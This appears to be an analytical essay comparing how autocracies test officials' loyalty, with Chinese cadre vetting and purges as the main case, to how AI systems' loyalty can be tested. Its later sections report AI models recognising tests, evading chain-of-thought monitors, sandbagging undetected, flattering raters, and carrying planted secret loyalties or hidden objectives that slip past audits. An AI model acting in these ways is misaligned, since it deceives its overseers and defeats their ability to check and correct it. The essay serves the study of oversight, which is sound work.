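Experiments reviewed in *AgentAbstain* (2026) suggest that current models are more inclined to guess than to ask. ClarifyMT-Bench found that ten language models all tended to ask too few questions, especially as conversations went on. In Noisy-ToolBench, agents given requests with missing or ambiguous details tended to make up the missing ones. CLAMBER found that models struggled to ask good questions even when they had noticed an ambiguity.

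*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) offers a likely explanation, which is that developers train models mainly to answer questions and much less to judge when a question needs clarifying. Telling a model to ask more often doesn't solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The ruler with the petitioners would find constant questions maddening, while vague ones would leave a record without settling anything.

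Li and colleagues propose training the skill with two rewards. One depends on whether the request really was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other scores each question by how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log *P*(correct answer, given the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without the reply).

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability stays at 0.2, the gain is zero.

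This method needs a correct answer for each request and a label marking the request as ambiguous or clear. For most office work, somebody can supply both. For strategically vague orders, the ruler would have to tell the engineers thousands of times what he really meant, which he was trying to avoid disclosing. He may not even have a settled meaning in mind if he intends to wait for the results before deciding what the order meant.

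The leading tests of vague instructions also assume that a definite instruction lies behind the vague one. *AM-Bench* takes a fully specified task and makes its goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. It judges all six resulting versions against the original task. *LHAW* (2026) gives agents vague versions of long tasks and a tool for asking the user, who can see the full original. It measures how often agents ask and how much each question improves their performance. It also varies how great a downside the agents believe asking has, which is close to what a ruler would want to control. Liu and colleagues' tasks rest on the same assumption, so a ruler may learn more from their results about his drafting errors than about his hints.

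A machine that guesses well on average may still be hard to govern with. *AM-Bench* points out that an agent that succeeds in one of three runs on every task has the same average score as one that succeeds every time on a third of the tasks. A ruler could learn to work with the second agent, because he would find out which orders he has to spell out. The first agent, given the same order, might pay petitioners in one county and detain them in the next, and the petitioners would soon learn of the difference from each other.

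### Training on approval

A model trained on people's approval may learn to tell them what they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

In 2005, Hassid reports, the new editor-in-chief of *China Youth Daily* drew up a plan to tie journalists' bonuses to how top officials received their articles. Li Datong, an editor there, objected in an open letter that one unhappy official could cost a reporter more than a month's salary. The paper never put that version of the plan into effect. Training a model on approval applies much the same scheme to every answer, and the model can't object publicly as Li did.

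It can also recreate some of the competition that Kershaw describes, even though no copy of the model wants to win. Suppose an AI administrator at first responds to vague orders harshly 10% of the time and mildly the rest of the time. Engineers repeatedly show the ruler's aides one response of each kind, and the aides prefer the harsh one 60% of the time. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of a harsh response by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

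| Training rounds | Share of harsh responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 86% |

A slight preference among the aides has become a strong tendency in the machine. Nobody ordered this, and the ruler may not know it has happened. The aides may not even share his taste for harshness, since each is also guessing which choice would please him.

The resemblance to Forster and Greiser has limits. The two men kept looking for ways to outdo each other, but the system's learned behavior stops changing when training stops. Engineers can also train it on measures other than approval, or reward it for expressing uncertainty. The competition for approval continues only if they keep retraining the system on new ratings, and it becomes more extreme only if raters keep preferring the more extreme response.

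A sycophantic machine may hurt the ruler more through what it tells him than through what it does. If it is trained on his ratings of its reports, he will usually rate one that describes a peaceful congress above one that mentions 400 detained petitioners. The training then rewards the machine for leaving out bad news, the fault he most resented in his governors. He can guard against this by asking it about matters where he already knows the truth, as he might test an official.

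## How autocracies test the loyalty of officials

For a ruler, loyalty means that an official keeps serving him even when the official would gain from betraying him. A ruler can catch an official lying by asking about something the ruler already knows, but this doesn't show whether the official would open the city gates to a rival.

Suppose a rival invites the governor of the grain province to join a plot. Let *s* be the chance that the plot succeeds with his help, *G* what he gains if it does, and *F* what he suffers if it fails. Betrayal would pay when

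*s* × *G* > (1 − *s*) × *F*.

If *G* and *F* are both 100 and *s* is 60%, a governor expects to gain 60 − 40 = 20 by joining. A loyal governor also places a value, *A*, on staying true to the ruler, out of gratitude, faith or ideology. He refuses to join if *A* is more than 20.

### Why ten good years prove little

Most governors rarely get a profitable chance to betray the ruler. Suppose such a chance comes along in 2% of years, four governors in five are loyal, and the disloyal ones take every chance they get. A disloyal governor then has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of a spotless ten-year record, so a record like that should raise the ruler's estimate that a governor is loyal from 80% to only 83%.

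The ruler would learn far more from a rebellion. If disloyal governors would join it nine times in ten, the estimated probability that a governor who stays at his post is loyal rises from 80% to about 98%. The Chinese Communist Party seems to recognise the difference. In a resolution adopted in October 2026, its Central Committee told the party to judge officials by their consistent conduct and also by how they behave at critical moments and under difficulty, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中共要求选拔干部不唯年龄学历 防止频繁调整岗位* (2026).

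Disloyal officials may even look better than loyal ones in quiet times, because they need promotion to reach a post where betraying the ruler is worthwhile. Shortly before the resolution, Xi Jinping warned in a party journal of "two-faced" officials. HK01's *解讀五中全會｜《決議》九大看點* (2026) summarises his complaint that they quickly and loudly declare support for the leadership's decisions, then ignore them, and are ready to abandon the leadership.

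A ruler can test his governors' loyalty by sending an agent who poses as a plotter. Even a disloyal governor will report the agent if he suspects a trap, so a report doesn't prove loyalty. The practice still helps the ruler, because it makes governors distrust real plotters too.

### Selecting, binding and watching

A ruler can try to select officials with a high *A*. He can bind them by making betrayal more harmful or less rewarding for them. He can also watch them to discover plots early, which lowers *s*.

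In the example, doubling the punishment to 200 deters betrayal because the governor's expected loss of 80 would exceed his expected gain of 60. Informants who cut the plot's chance of success to 45% have the same effect. In both cases, even a governor with no attachment to the ruler will stay at his post.

Constraining and monitoring officials makes their loyalty less necessary, but it also hides a lack of it. A governor who obeys because his sons are held hostage in the capital behaves like a loyal one until the sons escape.

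### How the Chinese party vets its cadres

The Chinese Communist Party controls the appointment and promotion of the officials it calls cadres. It vets their loyalty from early in their careers until they retire, and sometimes afterwards.

Vetting starts with a personnel file, which a cadre can't normally read. It records his education, family details, appraisals and any punishments. Some cadres have altered their birth dates in the file to look young enough for promotion. Promising cadres also spend weeks or months studying doctrine at a party school while the staff assess them, which tests their ability to recite the doctrine better than it tests their belief in it.

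Before an appointment, an inspection team interviews the candidate's superiors, colleagues and subordinates one at a time. The party also enforces "four musts" before any promotion, which a Xinhua commentary of November 2026 lists among the party's achievements. The team must review the candidate's file, verify his declaration of family and property, ask the discipline inspectors for their opinion, and follow up any specific complaint. The October resolution requires the party to hold people responsible for promoting a tainted candidate, which gives his sponsors a reason to check him more carefully.

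Once in office, the cadre works towards graded targets. Ordinary targets earn him points, harder ones count for more, and missing one of the few "veto" targets, such as preventing unrest, cancels good results elsewhere. The party also moves cadres between posts and usually keeps them from running the county they grew up in. A newcomer has fewer friends to plot with, and his successor may find whatever he hid. Under the resolution, the party should rotate cadres regularly, but not too often.

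China's discipline inspectors received 3.5 million letters and visits, dealt with 2.15 million leads and opened 800,000 cases in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官方公布1-9月纪检监察机关立案省部级及以上干部73人* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao also reports that a resolution adds checks on families whose wealth or spending clearly exceeds their normal income. It also requires each discipline office to report to the one above it at least every six months on how local leaders use their power.

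### Relatives, rival guards and shared guilt

Other autocracies depend more on kinship and fear. James Quinlivan's "Coup-Proofing" (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, describes rulers who give sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own sect or tribe. They build a second army to balance the first, and several security services that watch each other as well as the public.

Some rulers keep officials' families within reach. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns made provincial lords leave their wives and heirs in the capital. China uses a milder version, keeping cadres out of many important posts if their spouses and children have emigrated.

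Making officials complicit in crimes lowers *G*, the gain from switching sides. In 1979 Saddam Hussein accused dozens of senior members of Iraq's ruling party of plotting, and made their surviving colleagues join the firing squads. Men who had shot their comrades for him could expect little from the next government.

Saddam also relied on his family. He put his son-in-law Hussein Kamel in charge of Iraq's weapons programmes, but in August 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan with his wife, Saddam's daughter, and told United Nations inspectors about the weapons. Kamel went home six months later on the promise of a pardon, and relatives killed him within days. He had defected even though he had married into Saddam's family and had good reason to fear him.

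In "Preventing Coups d'État" (2018), Erica De Bruin found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who kept rival armed forces, but that creating a new force could provoke an attempt.

| Device | What it mainly does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel file | Selects | Records conduct in quiet times, and cadres falsify it |
| Party school | Selects | Rewards people who can act the part |
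| Inspection before appointment | Selects | Colleagues may be friends, rivals or afraid |
| Relatives and co-ethnics | Selects and binds | A relative may want the throne |
| Graded targets | Watches | Measures results, which a disloyal official can deliver |
| Rotation | Binds | Costs the ruler local knowledge |
| Discipline inspectors and rival services | Watches | The watchers need watching |
| Complicity in crimes | Binds | A rival can promise amnesty |
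| Family within reach | Binds | The family can escape |

### Whether results or connections win promotion

Researchers have tried to find out whether the Chinese Communist Party promotes officials for competence or loyalty by comparing their careers with economic growth in the places they ran. Promoting purely on results would select for competence, but a party that wanted loyalty might prefer people its leaders already knew.

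"Political Turnover and Economic Performance" (Li and Zhou 2005) followed China's top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that faster growth made promotion more likely and dismissal less likely. But "Getting Ahead in the Communist Party" (Shih, Adolph and Liu 2012), which studied the ranking of Central Committee members, found no evidence that growth led to a higher rank. It found that ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected did.

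The two results may conflict less than they seem to. "Does Performance Matter?" (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) compared counties, cities and provinces and found that economic performance mattered more for promotion at the lower levels. A disloyal county chief can't do the ruler much harm, so it makes sense to choose county chiefs for their results.

Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015), in "Political Selection in China", used officials' CVs to identify provincial leaders connected to top politicians. Good performance improved the chances of promotion more for connected leaders than for unconnected ones. They suggest that connections make junior officials more loyal, so the leadership can promote able people without risking its own removal. If so, personal ties would ease the trade-off between loyalty and competence.

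All four studies measure whom the leaders promoted, which shows at most whom they trusted. Learning whether that trust was justified requires looking at what happened to those officials after they were promoted.

### Millions of punishments and an empty high command

Chinese inspectors have punished 7.92 million people since late 2012, including 963 officials managed directly by the central leadership, according to figures from an October 2026 party press conference reported in People's Daily. The yearly total rose 10.6% in 2025, to 983,000, according to CNA's *China punishes 69 senior officials, as anti-corruption drive deepens* (2026).

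Few of these people did anything close to treason. In the first nine months of 2025, half of the misconduct cases that inspectors dealt with ended in criticism or a talk, and only 4.8% fell into the gravest category, which covers suspected crimes, according to Liberty Times' *中國前3季90省部級高幹遭立案調查 比2024全年還多* (2025). ABC Color's *China sanciona a 680.000 personas en 9 meses mientras el PCCh debate* (2026) reports that Chinese courts handled corruption and similar cases against about 40,000 people in all of 2025.

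The figures for senior officials are more relevant to loyalty. Inspectors punished 105 officials of provincial or ministerial rank and above in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 21 to 53 in the same months of each of the previous four years, according to UDN's *陸官場大清洗 前三季68萬人受處分、省部級及以上官員105人* (2026). Some of the increase probably comes from finishing old cases, because new cases at this level fell from 90 to 73.

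The Chinese Communist Party has expelled many of its most senior officials. Its Central Committee had 376 full and alternate members in 2022, and only 279 attended its meeting in October 2026, though purges don't explain every absence. According to The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences*, the meeting confirmed 33 expulsions from the party. The political scientist Chen Gang estimates that the party has expelled about a fifth of the full members. In The Straits Times' *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, he notes that the expelled members had come through the first ten years of Xi's anti-corruption campaign before they were promoted.

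Xi has also removed five of the seven members of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. One was Zhang Youxia, its vice-chairman since 2017, whom many observers considered Xi's closest military ally. In September 2026 the party expelled him and another general, Liu Zhenli. It accused them of corruption, forming factions and being "disloyal and dishonest to the party", according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026).

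### What a purge says about vetting

The number of disloyal officials the party purges doesn't show how many remain. A hundred purges could mean that it caught 90% of 111 disloyal officials or 10% of 1,000. The party presents the purges as a success, and Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) claims that they removed serious dangers hidden within the party, the state and the military. A system that caught nobody would be more worrying, but the party concedes in the resolution that it has yet to fundamentally solve the problem of impurity in its ranks.

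Critics suspect that Xi is using the campaign to remove rivals. ČT24's *Si upevňuje moc. Čistky v Číně zasahují i armádní špičky* cites Chong Ja Ian of Carnegie China, who thinks the scale of the purges may depend more on how secure Xi feels than on how much corruption there is. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst, expects Xi to keep removing Zhang's former subordinates until Zhang has no influence left in the army.

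Outsiders can't check whether the charges against Zhang are true, but both possibilities reflect badly on the vetting. Either every stage of selection passed a disloyal man and the inspectors took years to notice, or the system has condemned a loyal general.

He may also have been corrupt without being disloyal. A general who takes bribes on missile contracts causes agency loss, but he might still defend the ruler in a coup. Some rulers tolerate theft for this reason, and keep the evidence to bind the thief to them. The purges are therefore strong evidence that the party can't reliably certify its senior officers, but weaker evidence that many of them would have turned on Xi. He has held power since 2012, so binding and watching may have protected him even where selection failed.

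In protecting himself this way, Xi has lost experienced commanders. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior posts. Xi has also lost some of the people who monitored the military for him. Zhong Shaojun, a longtime aide whom Xi had once assigned to police corruption in the military commission, lost his seat in the legislature the same month. In Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026), Victor Shih says that Zhong's job was to be Xi's eyes and ears, but thinks the temptation was too great. The only general left on the commission is Zhang Shengmin, who built his career enforcing discipline rather than commanding troops.

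## How an AI system's loyalty can be tested, and by which regimes

A ruler who puts an AI in charge of a province can select, restrict and monitor it, as he would an official. AI companies already do something similar with their own models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, models of this class must pass an alignment check before the company's own staff can use them. They then run in stricter isolation, and monitoring systems examine everything they do, including their written reasoning.

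Of a ruler's methods of control, binding differs most between officials and AI systems. An AI system has no family to hold hostage and no pension to lose, so engineers can bind it only by limiting what it can do. They might let it draft an order to move troops but require a general to sign it, and prevent it from editing its own logs. The ruler must still vet the officials whose signatures are required.

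Governments have little practice at testing the loyalty of AI systems. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency can pose functionally the same risk as a disloyal employee, but that programmes for catching such employees have not yet adapted to AI.

Auditors have four main ways to check a model, and each needs a different kind of access. They can test its behaviour just by sending it messages. They need records from the servers it runs on to review its logs, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to look inside it, and its training data to find out what it learned from.

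### A thousand chances to betray

A ruler may wait decades to see what a governor does when a rival offers him a better post. Engineers can make an AI administrator the same offer a thousand times in an afternoon, varying the plotters' names, promises and chances of success. A governor who has reported a false plotter will suspect the next one, but engineers can restore the AI system to its earlier state after each test so that it has no memory of it.

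If the system would betray the ruler in a fraction *p* of such situations, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes 1,000 tests, the engineers can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 0.3%, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%.

This is much better evidence than a governor's ten quiet years, but it may not be enough. If real plotters approach copies of the system 100 times a year, a betrayal rate of 0.3% gives a 26% chance of at least one betrayal each year. To lower the limit to 0.03%, the engineers would need about 10,000 tests. They would also have to think of the right temptations, since a system that passes every test may still betray its ruler in a situation they never imagined.

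The ruler also has no long record of similar agents to learn from. Royal courts have studied ambitious governors for thousands of years, but AI companies replace their leading models every few months, and each new model may differ from the last in important ways. OpenAI judges Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor, so a ruler who had learned to supervise Sol would have had to learn again with Astra.

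### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic above assumes that the system can't tell a staged plot from a real one, but today's models often can. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. It scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model outscored its older ones.

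This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked to, but not whether they wonder about it unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. There is some evidence that they do wonder. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs in Apollo's tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions 20% of the time early in training and 80% by the end. These figures are lower limits, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

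Repeated tests would soon expose a disloyal system that can't always recognize them, if its mistakes were independent. Suppose it betrays the ruler only when it thinks the plot is real, and it mistakes a test for a real plot 5% of the time. Its chance of passing 100 tests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if all the tests share a giveaway, such as plotters who never misspell a word, a system that has noticed it will pass all 100. The ruler should therefore add different kinds of test before adding more of the same kind.

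The ruler can also keep staging plots after the system has started work. A disloyal machine is then less likely to accept a real offer, because it might be a test, just as his governors are when he sends them undercover plotters. This protection ends once the machine can verify that a plot is real, for example from satellite images of a rival's tanks around the palace, and by then the ruler badly needs it to be loyal.

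Engineers with access to a model's weights can try to weaken its awareness that it is being tested, which no interrogator could do to a governor. Studies that Li and colleagues review have found internal signals that accompany this awareness, and have shown that weakening or strengthening them changes how models behave in safety tests. Engineers could therefore repeat the staged plots with these signals weakened. If the model became less loyal, they would have evidence of disloyalty that many more ordinary tests might have missed.

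A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave less loyally than it would in real life. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A ruler who deletes every system that joins a simulated coup may therefore delete some that would have defended him in a real one.

### What the logs and the reasoning reveal

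Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If a governor plans to sell grain to a rival, the ruler has to infer it from his letters and spending. An AI administrator with the same plan might write it down, and the ruler could have another AI system read every line and stop the order. OpenAI now runs such monitoring whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, and says it takes significant computing power.

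An auditor may learn more from a model that writes down more of its reasoning. For *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in several models and had an AI auditor look for them. The auditor succeeded far more often when a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.79).

This method is less dependable with Astra. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

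OpenAI reports that these failures came largely from tests in which its staff had told the model to evade the monitors. It also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

The drop in flags probably reflects better conduct, but some of it could be because the model's reasoning reveals less to monitors. Astra had instructions to evade, but that shouldn't reassure a ruler much, because a disloyal engineer could give the ruler's administrator the same instructions.

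Future models may write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same parts of the network several times, so the model can do more of its reasoning without putting it into words. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

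### Hunting for a hidden objective

In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams of auditors examined a model that its makers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in how it was scored. The teams didn't know what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. The result is encouraging for a ruler, but it concerns one model and only four human teams.

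*AuditBench* repeats the exercise on a larger scale. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with its best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts. How the researchers had trained the models affected the success rate at least as much. Averaged over all the tools, the rate was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest.

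Across the whole benchmark, good prompting tools helped the investigator more than any tool that examined the models' internals. In one set of runs, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features helped the investigator detect a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 8 runs out of 16, up from 1. With good prompting tools, it detected the same behaviour in 15 of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often had the relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

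One of the internal tools was meant to make the models more honest. Like torture, it often produced false confessions of faults, which misled the investigator and cut its success rate to 22%.

These figures could be too low for a ruler with the best auditors, because the investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They could also be too high, because it worked from the premise that there was something to find in each model, and it could be wrong nine times without penalty. A ruler's auditors have to decide whether there is anything to find, and a false alarm about a sound system may force him to shut down the system that governs a province.

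### Secret loyalties

Of the behaviours an AI system might hide, loyalty to someone else should worry an autocrat most. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. The definition excludes loyalties that arise by accident in training. It would include a model that an autocrat had secretly made loyal to himself and then supplied to his parliament. His engineers may learn how to plant secret loyalties by building such a model for him.

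Secret loyalties vary in when they take effect and in how much they leave to the model's judgment. A narrow one might produce a fixed response to a fixed signal, while a broad one would have the model judge when and how to help its hidden master. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* presents the broad kinds, which existing research has hardly explored, as the most concerning.

Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that audits that only question the model miss them. They also mention a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. They consider the threat tractable because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular, which gives defenders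 something to look for.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to have a narrow loyalty to one politician and then audited them. Auditors who didn't know which politician the models served found nothing by questioning them. Auditors who knew did slightly better but still missed the loyalty most of the time. A model that checked samples of the training data did better and identified some of the planted examples, even when these were a small part of the data.

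The planted loyalty didn't appear reliably in conversations unlike those used to train it, which may partly explain why the auditors missed it and suggests that this one would have been of limited use to a plotter. Lamerton and Roger expect that a better-resourced attacker could make a more dependable loyalty, and that someone could also disguise the training data, so finding nothing suspicious in the data wouldn't rule out a planted loyalty.

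An autocrat has an advantage over the auditors Lamerton and Roger describe because he usually knows who his rivals are. His engineers could compare how the system treats each suspect with how it treats similar people who pose no threat. With 50 suspects, 200 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, they would need 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think that searching even a moderately broad set of possibilities takes too much computing power. A government protecting itself from a coup might pay for more computing than most, but guessing which situations to test would be harder.

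The ruler's own engineers may also have planted a secret loyalty in the system. Forethought warns that secret loyalties could be very hard to detect when AI developers are far ahead of their overseers, and that AI systems could pass them on to the next generation of models.

### What China tests before release

China has the most detailed official tests of any autocracy discussed so far. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services offered to the public, mainly those that could shape opinion or mobilise people, and supports their filing and registration. Testers draw their questions from banks that providers must update every month.

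| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 300 | Model refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items for each medium | At least 96% acceptable |

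The list of risks begins with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and goes on to harming the national image, several kinds of discrimination, and commercial offences. A model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics, because it has to answer some questions about China's political system, beliefs and heroic martyrs.

These tests measure what a model says. They may show the party whether a chatbot will insult it in front of millions of people, which is a real danger for a regime that depends on censorship. They reveal little about whether an AI administrator would obey a general planning a coup, because a disloyal model could recite the approved answers as easily as a two-faced cadre does at a party school.

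The 90% pass rate is also better at catching common faults than rare ones. A model that gives 999 acceptable answers out of 1,000, and in the other offers to help a general overthrow the government, scores 99.9%. The data check has a similar weakness. If one training item in 10,000 was planted to instil a loyalty, a sample of 4,000 has about a one in three chance of containing any such item, and an inspector looking for pornography or separatism may not recognise it.

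One clause that comes closer to loyalty requires providers to regularly inspect their models for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and deal with any they find. But the assessment only reviews whether the provider has a method for doing this and has kept records of using it. There is no sample size or pass rate. No country has an agreed pass mark for loyalty, though, and Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that one based on questioning would mean very little.

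China may well have stricter, secret tests for models that its army or police use. Under the public standard, services for public security and social governance need protection appropriate to the risk, but the standard gives no procedure for testing whom these services would obey. Its drafters included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. The party needs these companies' expertise to write the standard for their own models. According to an introductory note to the English translation, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it is unclear how enforceable the standard's more stringent measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and change their models so fast.

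### Building, adapting or renting

A regime's ability to test loyalty depends a good deal on where it gets its models. A state such as China, whose companies build their own, can in principle demand everything an auditor might want. A poorer state might download an open-weight model and adapt it with further training. Another might rent access to a model that a foreign company controls.

| | Builds models | Adapts open weights | Rents access |
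|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the supplier changes the model |
| Training data | Yes, if developers hand it over | Only what it added itself | No |
| Internals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logs and reasoning | Yes | Yes | Its own messages, and whatever the supplier shares |
| Who can most easily tamper | Domestic engineers and officials | The original developer and domestic engineers | The supplier and its government |

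The adapting regime has some advantages in testing a model's loyalty. It can run the model on its own servers, reset it at will, study its weights, and read what researchers elsewhere have discovered about the same model. But it lacks the original training data, where Lamerton and Roger had the most success in finding a planted loyalty. Its engineers could train the model further to try to remove any hidden loyalty, but they couldn't be sure whether they had removed it or only changed when it appears.

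A regime that rents its AI system can stage as many temptations as it can afford. This testing has some value because the best tools in *AuditBench* worked by prompting, though some of them need more control over the input than a supplier may allow. The results go out of date whenever the supplier updates the model. If the supplier doesn't announce the update, the ruler may be relying on a version that nobody in his country has tested.

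Renting an AI system also gives the ruler some protection. A supplier caught helping to overthrow one customer would alarm its others, so it has a commercial reason to stay loyal. The ruler could also rent from two companies in rival countries and have each model check the other's orders, as some rulers keep two armies. This works less well if both suppliers' governments want him removed.

Real governments can mix these arrangements. The United Arab Emirates, for example, wants its AI systems on government infrastructure but also works with foreign technology firms. Hosting a foreign model at home makes it easier for the government to keep the logs and harder for outsiders to read them, but doesn't in itself give it the right or the skill to inspect the weights.

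Building models at home gives the ruler the most ways to test them, but it also gives more of his own subjects a chance to corrupt them. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that insiders have direct access to training systems and data, whereas a foreign state has to break in, recruit an insider or compromise a supplier. For a ruler whose main fear is invasion or foreign pressure, the better testing is worth the added risk from insiders. If he mainly fears his own generals and security chiefs, he might be safer with a model that none of them helped build, even though he could test it less thoroughly.

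### Whether bad news reaches the testers

A ruler's engineers can't test an AI system in every situation where it might be disloyal, so they will start with situations in which other systems have failed. An autocracy that censors embarrassing news may keep its own testers from learning of these failures. If an AI administrator in one province sends grain to the wrong buyer and the governor's office hushes it up, the engineers in the next province won't think to test for it.

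Censorship matters less for foreign models, because closed regimes can read what developers in open countries publish. OpenAI reported publicly that Astra could evade its monitors, and Beijing's engineers can design tests around that finding without reporting any failures of their own. Closed regimes would mainly lack information about domestic models and how their own officials use them.

An autocrat can also keep an incident out of the newspapers while requiring companies to report it to him. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report newly discovered security flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days, and have restricted what anyone may publish about them. A similar rule for disloyal or erratic AI behaviour could give the state a fuller record of incidents than any democracy has, because companies in democracies can often decide what to disclose.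 The state could also demand weights, logs and training data with the reports.

But the power to demand a report doesn't guarantee an honest one. Suppose a company discovers that its system has been ignoring orders. If it reports the fault, it suffers a penalty *R*. If it hides the fault, the ruler finds out with probability *c* and imposes a larger penalty, *F*. It will report only if

*c* × *F* > *R*.

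With *c* at 25%, *F* at 300 and *R* at 100, the company loses an average of 75 by hiding a fault and 100 by reporting it, so it keeps quiet. The ruler could raise *F*, but rulers who treat failure as disloyalty tend to raise *R* as well. He could instead cut *R* to 20 by promising not to punish anyone who reports a fault promptly, and the company would then do better to report it. Its managers would have to believe him, which is hard if they remember Hussein Kamel, who returned to Iraq in 1996 on a promise of pardon and was killed within days.

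## Loyal behaviour that fails in new situations

Even if companies reported every fault to the ruler, he would learn only about situations that had already arisen. His AI administrator may serve him well in all of these and then fail in one that nobody foresaw.

Suppose engineers train the grain province's administrator to supply the ruler's army, and score it on the tonnes that reach the soldiers. In every training year the army spends the winter in the capital. Then rebels take the capital and the army retreats to a port, but the administrator keeps sending its convoys to the capital, on time and by the best roads. It had learned to supply the capital, which until then had been the same as supplying the army. AI researchers call this misgeneralization, when a system remains competent but behaviour that was right in training and testing is wrong in a new situation.

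If the engineers had scored the system on tonnes of grain reaching the capital, the fault would be a bad specification, because the system would have done exactly what they asked. But the score they used was right throughout, and it drops as soon as the rebels start eating the grain. The failure also differs from deceit, since a deceitful administrator would know that it was meant to feed the army and would do so only until it could help the rebels. A system that misgeneralizes isn't concealing anything, so it may list the convoys' destination in its daily log, where any clerk could spot the mistake.

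### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

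A test score can make this failure look less complete than it is. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59% of levels, because the coin is often on its path, but the baseline agent got it in 55.5%. Even this small difference may have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues define the failure by two conditions. The system earns little reward in the new situation, and on average

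*P*(behaviour | it pursues some goal) > *P*(behaviour | it follows an aimless rule).

An agent that walks into a wall until time runs out fails the second condition, because it has lost its competence. If an agent meets both conditions, an observer can estimate which goal it is pursuing:

*P*(goal | behaviour) ∝ *P*(behaviour | goal) × *P*(goal).

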